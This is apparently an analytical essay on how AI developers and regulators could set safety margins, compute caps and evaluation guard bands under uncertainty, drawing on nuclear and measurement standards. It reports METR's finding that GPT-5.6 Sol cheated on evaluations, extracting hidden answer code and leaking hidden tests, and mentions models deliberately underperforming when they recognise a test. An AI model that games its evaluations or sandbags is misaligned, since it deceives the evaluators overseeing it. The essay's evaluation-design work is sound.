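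The August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also states its main claims about misaligned models in words, such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely". One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and another 10%. With the standard deviation of 0.3 and tests every 4x, the buffer would need to be 20x for 1% and about 10x for 10% in the worst timing.

Anthropic has since added a time margin. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. In the essay that announced the plan, chief executive Dario Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time. The wait stops a new model from immediately speeding up work on its successor, but Anthropic can still use older models for that work.

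### Alert thresholds at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in a similar way. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions call the test result that indicates a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests the "alert threshold". Google DeepMind can lower this threshold or test more often if progress becomes too fast for the existing buffer.

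This definition gets the purpose of a margin right, because it ties the alert to what could happen before the next test. But the size of the margin depends on what probability "may" stands for, which the framework doesn't specify. Suppose tests occur every 6x and the distance to the critical level has a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude. An alert 6x below the critical level then leaves a 50% chance of reaching that level before the next test, if the timing is as bad as possible. Reducing the chance to 5% requires an alert 19x below, and reducing it to 1% requires 30x.

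OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version defines High and Critical capability levels and uses automated tests with "indicative thresholds". A score above one of these thresholds suggests that the model may have reached a capability level and leads to closer study. An internal safety group then weighs all the evidence. OpenAI does not say how far below the dangerous level an indicative threshold should be, or how likely a model scoring below it is to be dangerous.

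In these documents, none of the three companies derives its margin from a stated probability. In December 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assessed twelve AI companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, and the companies generally did not define quantitative risk tolerances. A developer needs such a tolerance to work out how large its margin should be, even if its predictive distribution is excellent.

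### How nuclear regulators replaced stacked margins

Nuclear regulators faced a similar choice between fixed margins and calculated uncertainty. In the United States, a company that wants to run a reactor has to show that the metal tubes around the fuel would not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) if a pipe broke and the reactor lost its coolant. Engineers calculate this temperature with a computer model because nobody can test it by breaking a pipe in the plant.

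Rules from the 1970s required nuclear reactor safety analyses to use deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, analysts had to assume that the fuel would produce 20% more heat after shutdown than the standard estimate. Each assumption was cautious, but nobody knew how cautious the combined result was.

The running example shows how quickly such assumptions add up. Suppose the uncertainty in T comes from three independent sources of equal size: the forecast of training loss, the link from loss to capability, and the effect of fine-tuning. Each then has a standard deviation of 0.404, and together they give 0.7. A regulator that sets every source at its own 5% quantile gets a cap of

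27 − 3 × 1.645 × 0.404 = 25.0

or 10^25 FLOP. The chance that danger begins below this cap is 0.2%, not 5%, because all three sources are unlikely to be that bad at once. If the regulator meant to accept a 5% risk, it has forbidden seven times more compute than necessary. If the sources were strongly correlated, though, the stacked cap would be about right.

In 1988, after years of experiments had improved the computer models, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to let engineers use their best estimate of each quantity, as long as they also calculated the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. The Commission later accepted 95% as high enough. Companies could still use the old method, which relied on pessimistic assumptions and didn't require them to quantify uncertainty.

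### The 95/95 criterion

The usual standard for the newer method is called 95/95. The engineers must report a temperature that is, with 95% confidence, at least as high as the 95th percentile of the possible temperatures. The first 95 is the percentage of the distribution that the reported temperature must cover. The second is the confidence level, which is needed because the engineers know the distribution only from a limited number of computer runs.

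They can meet this standard with a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in the 1940s. For each run, a program randomly draws a value for every uncertain input from its distribution and calculates the peak temperature. Each run has a 95% chance of giving a temperature below the true 95th percentile. The chance that all of 59 independent runs do so is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. Otherwise, the hottest run is at or above the 95th percentile, and this has probability

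1 − 0.95^59 = 0.951

With 58 runs, the figure is 0.949, just short of the standard. If the hottest of the 59 runs is below 2,200°F, the design meets the temperature limit.

The method does not assume a normal distribution, and 59 runs are enough whether the model has five uncertain inputs or fifty. However, the bound is usually too high, because the hottest of 59 runs falls, on average, at about the 98th percentile. Covering the 99th percentile takes 299 runs, and covering the 99.9th takes 2,995.

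The danger for a compute cap is that T turns out lower than expected, so a regulator would use the lowest of 59 random values of T. In the running example, this would typically be about 25.4, giving a cap of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas the true 5% quantile gives 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Wilks's method is useful when each run of the forecasting model takes a lot of compute, but a regulator whose model takes little has no reason to accept the lower cap, because it can draw a million values and read off the quantile almost exactly.

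### What carries over to AI

The form of the nuclear standard would work for AI. A developer could state what share of outcomes its margin must cover and with what confidence, and publish its best estimate separately from the margin. An auditor could then check each part, and the developer could reduce the margin when better evidence narrowed the distribution. Under this approach, Anthropic's original scheme would have replaced "6x" with a statement such as "we are 95% confident that no more than 5% of models would pass the dangerous level before a test caught them".

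The evidence behind the standard is much harder to reproduce. The 95% confidence in Wilks's method covers only the randomness of the 59 draws. If the computer model is wrong or the input distributions are too narrow, the highest temperature from those runs can be far too low, and more runs won't help. Nuclear engineers reduce this risk by comparing their models with experiments. In the Loss-of-Fluid Test programme in Idaho, they repeatedly simulated pipe breaks in a small working reactor built for the purpose and measured the temperatures. Full-sized plants differ from test reactors, but the physics of heat and water is the same in both.

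AI developers have no equivalent for a capability that no model has yet reached, and their training methods keep changing. They could at least use a range of harmless skills as proxies for dangerous ones. For each skill, they could measure the gap in effective compute between the first model to pass an easy test and the first to pass a much harder one. The spread of these gaps would give an empirical estimate of the standard deviation, which the illustration set at 0.3.

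Wilks's reasoning also shows that a short record supports only a weak bound. If a developer had measured the distance for 59 independent skills, and the dangerous capability behaved like them, the smallest distance would be a 95/95 bound on the buffer, meaning 95% confidence that it covers at least 95% of cases. With ten skills, the same confidence applies to covering only 74% of cases. Ten skills that improve together in the same few models would count as fewer than ten independent skills.

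## Judging whether a tested model has crossed a threshold

Once a developer has trained a model, it can test the model's abilities instead of forecasting them. A test score is still an estimate, because evaluators see a limited number of attempts at a limited set of tasks. Treating the score as the model's true ability is another use of the plug-in rule.

### Sampling error

Claude Opus 4.5 failed all 15 attempts at the simulated 32-step network attack, so the point estimate of its success rate is zero. But a model that succeeds 18% of the time has a 5% chance of failing 15 times in a row. So the attempts rule out only success rates above 18%, at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1% would take 299 failures in a row.

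*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a threshold that a model meets when it completes the attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. If a model's true rate is 10%, there is a 35% chance that ten attempts will all fail, but only a 0.5% chance that fifty will. A developer that runs fewer attempts is therefore less likely to find that its model has crossed the threshold. If the rule instead required the developer to show that the rate was below some limit, running fewer attempts would make that harder to show.

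Repeating the same tasks reduces uncertainty about a model's success rate less than adding new tasks does. Suppose evaluators run ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 attempts then carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the standard error of a 50% success rate is about 12 percentage points, compared with 5 if all 100 were independent.

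Hard tasks are usually the scarcest, and a test with too few of them can't measure the upper limit of a strong model's ability. OpenAI's upcoming model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on known software flaws, but a perfect score gives only a lower bound on ability. OpenAI was also concerned that Astra's training data had included the answers, so it built a replacement test from 20 recently disclosed flaws (*Path to Astra*, 2026). With 20 independent items, a score of 50% would have a 95% interval from 27% to 73%.

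### Weak elicitation

Testing a model on more tasks reduces sampling error but doesn't correct weak elicitation, which makes the score too low on every task. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do by giving it suitable tools, instructions and time. A score may also be too low because the model refuses to attempt a dangerous task, or recognises the test and deliberately does badly.

A developer can reduce these problems by giving outside evaluators better access. To evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, METR (2026) received a "railfree" version of the model, its raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding tools. Such access makes a large underestimate less likely, but it doesn't show how much ability remains hidden.

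### One model, three time horizons

The same evaluation shows how much a result can depend on scoring. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

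METR normally counts such runs as failures, but it also calculated the result two other ways. The last column below compares each result with a hypothetical capability threshold of 16 hours.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Chance of exceeding 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 26% to 29% |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 81% to 96% |
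| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | | |

These chances are rough estimates, based on reading METR's confidence intervals as probability distributions and assuming that the logarithm of the time horizon is normally distributed. They are ranges because the intervals are lopsided, so the result depends on whether the spread is estimated from the whole interval or only from the side nearer 16 hours.

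Under METR's usual scoring, the plug-in rule puts the model below the threshold, but the interval around the same estimate implies roughly a one-in-four chance that the model is above it. Under either of the other scoring choices, the point estimate is above the threshold.

The interval from 5 to 40 hours understates METR's uncertainty because it leaves out the possibility that counting cheating as failure is wrong. The estimates from the other two ways of scoring cheating both lie outside it. Someone who gave the three scoring methods illustrative weights of 60%, 30% and 10% would put the chance of exceeding 16 hours at about half. A predictive distribution has to include uncertainty about the scoring method, just as a forecast has to include uncertainty about the formula.

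None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting a cheating run as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success assumes that the model could have solved every task on which it cheated. Discarding the runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. It could still bias the result if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve. The right choice also depends on the danger being assessed. Breaking into a test environment is weak evidence about a model's ability to do honest research, but it may be direct evidence of hacking skill.

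METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI supplied those benchmark scores and had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

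Agreeing on the scoring rules before testing would at least prevent anyone from choosing the most convenient result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should define capability thresholds clearly when they design a test, rather than debate them after seeing the results. It also recommends including tasks within a margin of the critical level, which would show whether a model is approaching it.

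### Guard bands

Inspectors in other industries face the same problem when they measure a product against a legal limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide to measurement in inspections, distinguishes the limit on the true value from the limit on the reading. The gap between the two is called a guard band. Without one, an inspector accepts any item with a reading within the legal limit, and an accepted item can have up to a 50% chance of breaking that limit.

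A common guard band is twice the standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the inspector's distribution for the true value. If that distribution is normal, an accepted item has at most a 2.3% chance of breaking the limit. The chance is highest when the reading is right at the acceptance limit.

Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous if it can solve at least 60% of a large class of hacking tasks. Evaluators test a model on 100 independent tasks from that class, so its measured success rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The table shows how often models with different true success rates would pass.

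| True success rate | Pass below 60% | Pass below 55% | Pass below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (safe) | 99.9% | 98% | 84% |
| 52% (safe) | 95% | 73% | 34% |
| 58% (safe) | 66% | 27% | 5% |
| 62% (dangerous) | 34% | 8% | 0.8% |

With no guard band, about a third of models at 62% pass. A ten-point guard band reduces this to less than 1%, but it also fails two-thirds of the safe models at 52%. For a given test, moving the acceptance limit reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

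A better test can reduce both. With 400 independent tasks, the standard uncertainty falls to about 2.5 points, so a five-point guard band gives the same 2.3% maximum. A safe model at 52% then passes 88% of the time.

As with the cap, the size of the guard band should depend on how harmful each of the two errors is relative to the other. If one is 19 times as harmful as the other, the tolerance is again 5%, which requires a guard band of 1.645 times the standard uncertainty, or 8.2 points with 100 tasks. For the 16-hour threshold, the same tolerance would require a reading of 6.7 hours or less under METR's usual scoring, so GPT-5.6 Sol, with a reading of 11.3 hours, would fail.

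A guard band can also protect the person or company under inspection. In an example from OIML, police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h before they issue a ticket. Their radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, so they issue tickets only for readings of at least 107 km/h. A regulator would be using this kind of guard band if it restricted a model only after clear proof of danger. If it tested models on 100 tasks and restricted only those that scored above 70%, a dangerous model with a true success rate of 62% would face restrictions 5% of the time.

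OIML's method assumes that inspectors have already corrected every significant systematic error they know of. Capability tests rarely meet this condition, because evaluators know that weak elicitation may lower scores, but not by how much. If it lowers them by eight points, the chance that a dangerous model with a true score of 62% scores below 50% rises from 0.8% to 21%. Evaluators would have to estimate the shortfall and include the uncertainty of that estimate in the guard band. If they estimated the shortfall at eight points with a standard deviation of six, then with a 5% tolerance they could judge the model below the threshold only if it scored about 39% or less.

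### Combining a test with the forecast

The guard bands above assume that evaluators know little about the model before the test. A forecast based on training compute can give them some information beforehand, so the same test result can justify different decisions about different models.

Suppose a test detects 80% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. In the running example, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP has about an 8% chance of having the dangerous capability. Passing the test lowers this chance to about 2%, and failing raises it to about 40%. A model trained with 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP starts at 24%, and passing lowers its chance only to about 6.5%. If both models passed, a regulator with a 5% tolerance would allow the smaller one and ask for more evidence on the larger one.

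METR made a similar judgement informally when it used the long-term trend to interpret its results for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reasonable as long as the trend continues, but it makes a sudden jump in ability easier to dismiss as a measurement problem.

### When a developer cannot rule out a crossing

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. These safeguards, the company's ASL-3 standard, protect the model's weights from theft and limit its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic adopted them as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed them, because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on important tests and the company "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard".

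One of those tests compared a control group with people who had the model's help in planning how to acquire a bioweapon. According to the notes *Primers • Claude 4*, the control group scored 25% and the group using Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. The ratio was 2.53, and Anthropic regarded a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable.

The plug-in rule would have put the model within the limit, because the estimated ratio of 2.53 is below 2.8. But the chance that the true ratio exceeded 2.8 was about 36% if the 13 points are 95% margins, and about 43% if they are standard errors. (Both figures treat the logarithm of the ratio as normally distributed, which is crude for groups with such large errors.) Anthropic therefore had good reason not to treat the estimate as safely below the limit.

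Anthropic also planned to keep testing the model and could remove the safeguards if it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. A false alarm does less harm when the precaution can be reversed, so it makes sense to act on a lower probability of danger.

OpenAI made a similar decision about Astra. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

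Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the evidence as preliminary and said that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that it did, after experts had seen Astra discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. Because OpenAI acted before the evidence was conclusive, stronger controls were in place about three weeks before the company was confident it needed them.

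Successful attacks of this kind are stronger evidence than a benchmark average because they show directly that the model has the ability. They still leave some room for judgement because OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" systems without giving a number.

"Cannot rule out" works like a rule based on the tail of a distribution, because the developer acts on a possible crossing even when its best estimate puts the model below the threshold. But the phrase includes no cutoff for how small the remaining probability has to be. Taken literally, it would apply to every model, since even 299 failures in a row leave some chance of success on the next attempt. Developers do rule things out, though. Anthropic, for example, ruled out the need for still stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, so it must have accepted some remaining risk without putting a number on it.

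Like "very unlikely" in Anthropic's risk report, "cannot rule out" could mean a probability above 1% to one developer and above 20% to another. Measurement standards avoid this ambiguity. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the British accreditation body, includes examples in which a laboratory accepts an item only if the probability of a false acceptance is no higher than a set maximum. A developer could similarly promise stronger safeguards whenever the chance that a model has crossed the threshold exceeds 5%. It would still have to defend its estimate, but outsiders would know what standard it had to meet.

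### Detecting a crossing late

Evaluators usually monitor a series of increasingly capable models, not just one. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of how late they might notice that a model has crossed a threshold. It places all dangerous capabilities on a single scale and uses the highest level that any test demonstrates to estimate how dangerous an AI system is. Because tests can miss abilities but never detect ones that don't exist, the estimate is a lower bound and is too low on average.

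In the main example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is 5, and AI systems become more dangerous by one unit per time step. Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which measures how thoroughly evaluators test for that level of danger. The chance of missing a crossing is

e^(−R)

where R is the detection rate added up over all levels between the threshold and the system's true level.

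Rates of 2 and 0.5 per unit reproduce the published results. At a rate of 2, evaluators detect the crossing after an average of 0.5 time steps and almost never miss it. At a rate of 0.5, the average delay is 1.5 steps, and the chance that they still haven't noticed the crossing when systems reach level 10 is e^(−0.5 × 5), or 8%.

Evaluators are much more likely to miss a crossing if testing becomes sparse at higher levels, perhaps because they lack the money to develop harder tests. If the detection rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, then for evaluators who started with a rate of 0.5, R is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of missing the crossing rises from 8% to 41%. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested part of the scale, the chance can exceed 80%.

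The average delay is a misleading measure of this decline. Among the crossings that evaluators detect, it falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because most of the late detections have become misses. A regulator that judged its testing programme by how quickly it caught past crossings would think the programme had improved.

Evaluators who test only at the highest levels would see little sign of danger as systems approached the threshold, and might conclude that it was still far away. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. They also suggest that competition could weaken testing over time, as developers spend less on new tests while their models become more capable. Estimates could be quite accurate at first and then fall far behind just as systems cross the threshold.

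An earlier alert can make up for some of the delay. To have a 95% chance of an alert by the time systems reach the threshold at level 5, evaluators with a detection rate of 2 would have to set the alert at level 3.5. With a rate of 0.5, they would have to set it six units below the threshold, which is below the bottom of the scale.

These numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that detection rates are hard to infer from real tests. The assumption that tests never give false alarms is also unrealistic, as METR's experience with cheating shows. If evaluators ran 50 independent tests above a system's true level, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. If they took the highest result as their estimate, a false alarm would lead them to overstate the danger, so they would need to confirm a surprising result before relying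 on it.

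## Setting limits when the distribution is doubtful

A regulator needs a distribution to use the quantile rule, and that distribution may deserve little trust. If no model has shown a capability, there are no past cases to count, so a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of 0.7 would have to come from fitted curves and expert judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus about frontier AI and attributes it to the pace of technological change. Under those conditions, a 5% quantile stated to two decimal places may be falsely precise.

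Interested parties can also shape a distribution in ways that outsiders may not notice. Suppose a developer persuades the regulator to lower the standard deviation to 0.3 while keeping the best estimate at 27. The 5% quantile rises from 25.85 to 26.51, so the largest legal run grows 4.5-fold. A group that wants less training can argue for a wider spread. If the rule uses only a point prediction, the two sides can argue only over the best estimate, which is easier for the public to follow.

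These are good reasons not to trust any one distribution very much, but they favour the point prediction only if a wrong distribution leads to a worse cap than the point prediction does.

### What a wrong distribution costs

We can test this with the running example. Overshooting is again nineteen times as bad as stopping short, and *b* is the loss from forbidding one order of magnitude of harmless training. The regulator believes the mean of T is 27. Except where noted in the table, it also believes the standard deviation is 0.7, and both beliefs are correct.

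| The regulator's mistake | Cap from its distribution | Expected loss | Expected loss at the plug-in cap of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.85 | 1.44b | 5.59b |
| Believes the standard deviation is 0.3 | 26.51 | 2.5b | 5.59b |
| Believes the standard deviation is 1.4 | 24.70 | 2.3b | 5.59b |
| True mean is 26 | 25.85 | 4.4b | 19.5b |
| True mean is 28 | 25.85 | 2.2b | 1.5b |

Misjudging the spread by a factor of two in either direction loses about 1b, while ignoring it loses more than 4b. If the centre is right, a distribution that is too narrow can't do worse than the plug-in rule, because the plug-in rule is equivalent to assuming a spread of zero, and any larger spread, up to the true one, moves the cap closer to the best cap. The false-precision objection therefore applies most strongly to the point prediction, which implies the most precision.

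A spread that is too wide can do worse, but at this cost ratio only if the regulator assumes a standard deviation above 3.4, nearly five times the true value. That would put the cap below about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

An error in the mean is more dangerous. If danger tends to begin an order of magnitude earlier than the regulator thinks, the distribution-based cap loses three times as much as it would with the correct mean, and the plug-in cap loses over four times more than that. The plug-in rule does better only if the true mean is above about 27.7, because its overly high cap then happens to offset the error in the forecast.

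Using the full distribution helps less when the two errors are almost equally bad. Suppose overshooting is only twice as bad as stopping short. The best cap is then the one-third quantile, 26.70, with an expected loss of 0.76b, compared with 0.84b for the plug-in cap. Using the correct distribution reduces the expected loss by only about 0.07b, before rounding. A regulator that assumes a standard deviation of 2.1, three times the true value, sets the cap at 26.10 and has an expected loss of 1.00b, which is worse than using the point prediction. The two errors could well be similarly bad when deciding how many inspectors to hire, since a shortage and a surplus may do similar harm, but they are unlikely to be when capping dangerous training.

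### How well people have forecast AI

Forecasters' past results give some idea of which errors to expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a tournament held in 2022 with 169 participants, some of them domain experts and others superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions. By the time of the report, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. On four of them, about AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the participants had given these average probabilities to what then happened:

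| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

How bad this record is depends on how closely the four outcomes are related. Under the superforecasters' probabilities, the chance of all four was about 0.003% if the outcomes were independent, and 2.3% if they occurred together as often as their separate probabilities allow. The second figure is probably closer because better language models raise scores on all four tests, so the record amounts to something like one or two large surprises.

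A more recent panel made a similar error. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best accuracy on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed on 20 December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

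That score comes from a small test of 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a reader's comment on the institute's post. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would get five or more right about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of several new models does so is higher. The forecast was still wrong, since the question asked for the highest score, but the score is weaker evidence of a jump in ability than it seems.

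Other forecasts from the same period had different errors. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that collected predictions for 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also from the AI Futures Project, puts the revenue error at about a factor of two. One participant, who published the results on Planned Obsolescence, was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Participants in the 2022 tournament also overestimated climate technology. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024,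 but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

### Bias and excessive confidence

A forecaster is biased if the outcomes tend to fall on one side of the forecasts, and overconfident if the stated ranges are too narrow. Bias is corrected by shifting the distribution, and overconfidence by widening it. If the regulator knew that its estimates of T were half an order of magnitude too high on average, it would lower the mean to 26.5 and the cap to 25.35. If it knew only that the centre might be off by that much in either direction, it would add an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total standard deviation would rise to 0.86 and the cap would fall to 25.59.

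The four AI surprises in the tournament were all in the same direction, which looks like bias. A regulator should hesitate before correcting for it by a fixed amount, because forecasters also learn from their errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found in spring 2026 that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. Applying a correction from 2022 to forecasts made in 2026 could adjust for the same bias twice.

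Forecasters in the tournament also predicted what AI would achieve by a certain date, whereas T is a level of compute. Their forecasts of progress may be too low because they underestimate how much money developers will spend or how much each unit of compute will achieve. Only the second error is relevant to T. The record is therefore a better guide to how soon models will reach the cap than to the level of compute at which they become dangerous.

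The most direct measure of overconfidence is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecasters' stated ranges. The probabilities in the table don't measure it, and neither does comparing medians with outcomes. Hu and colleagues found good coverage for their network, but it made forecasts only after a training run had started. Measuring coverage for forecasts made years ahead takes a long record. For example, coverage would look poor if a panel's 90% ranges contained only seven of ten independent outcomes, but a perfectly calibrated panel would do as badly or worse 7% of the time.

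The tournament results are also relevant to whose distribution to use. Individual experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on short-term questions, and neither group beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend either. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to beliefs about long-term risk, so the regulator can't settle a dispute about extreme dangers by checking who had the better record.

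Combining forecasts improves the central estimate, but the regulator needs to keep the experts' disagreement in the combined distribution. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each made up roughly half of the total variation in forecasts. If the total standard deviation of T were 0.7 and the variation divided in the same way, a typical expert's own distribution would have a standard deviation of about 0.5. A regulator that consulted one such expert, with a central estimate of 27, would set the cap at 26.19, which would allow more than twice as much compute as a cap based on the pooled distribution.

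### Rules that need less than a full distribution

Suppose three advisers agree that the mean of T is 27 but estimate its standard deviation at 0.3, 0.7 and 1.4. If the regulator has no good reason to believe one adviser over the others, it can use a rule that considers all three estimates.

Under the worst-case rule, the regulator finds each cap's highest expected loss across the three distributions and picks the cap for which that loss is lowest. Here the widest distribution gives the highest loss at every cap, so the regulator plans for 1.4 and sets the cap at 24.70.

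Under minimax regret, the regulator chooses the cap with the smallest maximum regret. A cap's regret is its expected loss minus that of the best cap for the correct distribution, which is how much the regulator loses by not knowing which adviser is right. A low cap causes regret if the spread is 0.3, because it forbids a lot of training for little protection, and a high cap causes regret if the spread is 1.4. The two regrets are equal at a cap of 25.58, where each is 0.80b.

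Mixing gives each distribution a weight and averages the probabilities. With equal weights, a cap of 25.46 leaves a 5% chance that danger begins below it. Averaging the three advisers' caps instead gives 25.68, which raises that chance to 6.8% under the mixture. The widest distribution contributes most of this chance, and averaging the caps gives that distribution too little influence.

| Rule | Cap | Loss if the spread is 0.3 | Loss if it is 0.7 | Loss if it is 1.4 |
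|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 27 | 2.39b | 5.59b | 11.2b |
| Trust the middle adviser | 25.85 | 1.15b | 1.44b | 4.39b |
| Minimax regret | 25.58 | 1.42b | 1.53b | 3.69b |
| Equal mixture | 25.46 | 1.54b | 1.61b | 3.46b |
| Worst case | 24.70 | 2.30b | 2.30b | 2.89b |

The plug-in cap has the highest expected loss in every column. Minimax regret and the mixture give nearly the same cap, and both add little expected loss if the middle adviser is right. The worst-case rule protects best against the widest spread, but it allows less than a seventh of the compute that minimax regret allows. That is hard to justify unless the regulator gives the widest distribution a lot of weight or cares much more about bad surprises than its loss function reflects.

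If the advisers agree on a standard deviation of 0.7 but place the mean anywhere from 26 to 28, the worst-case rule and minimax regret give the same cap, 25.51. The expected loss under that cap is at most 2.5b, whereas under the plug-in cap it could reach 19.5b.

The set of distributions might come from rival scaling formulas, several expert panels, or near-best fits to one dataset. Of the three rules, only the mixture needs a weight for each distribution.

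### A ceiling and a deadline at every plausible productivity

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies worst-case reasoning to a regulator's rule for AI development. The regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe, here an irreversible loss of human control over AI, without making any stage of development more than a year late, because a rival could overtake. Whether it can do both depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

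The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. One developer divides its compute among serving customers, improving capability and doing safety research. The hazard, meaning the monthly rate at which catastrophe arrives if it has not happened yet, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × (speed of progress)] × e^(−S)

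F is the model's capability. The first term, h(F), is the danger of using a model with that capability, and it accumulates for as long as the model exists. The second term is the danger of moving to a stronger model, which depends on how much capability increases, not on how long the increase takes. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves both dangers. Safety research builds S at a rate proportional to its productivity, *a*, which is unknown.

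A promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds at every level of research productivity the regulator cannot rule out. Higher productivity always makes the promises easier to keep, so the regulator has to check only the lowest of these levels, which Gan calls the productivity bound.

The numbers come from a scenario in which development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. With no safety knowledge, the final model's own hazard would be about 57 times the chosen ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. At the scenario's central productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all compute goes to safety research, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline is 30 months, 12 months longer than development at full speed. If productivity is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the central value, no policy can meet both the hazard ceiling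 and the deadline.

That calculation leaves no compute for developing the model, so Gan also constructs a policy that covers both development and safety research. For the first 12 months, the developer stops improving capability and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows the original 18-month path a year late. Because compute quadruples in a year, capability research that would have used half of the compute now needs only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. Under this policy, the developer keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the central value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, the analysis does not show whether any policy would work.

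At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the central case. It reduces the value of AI services over five years by 13%. Most of that loss comes at the start, because customers receive no services for the first 30 months.

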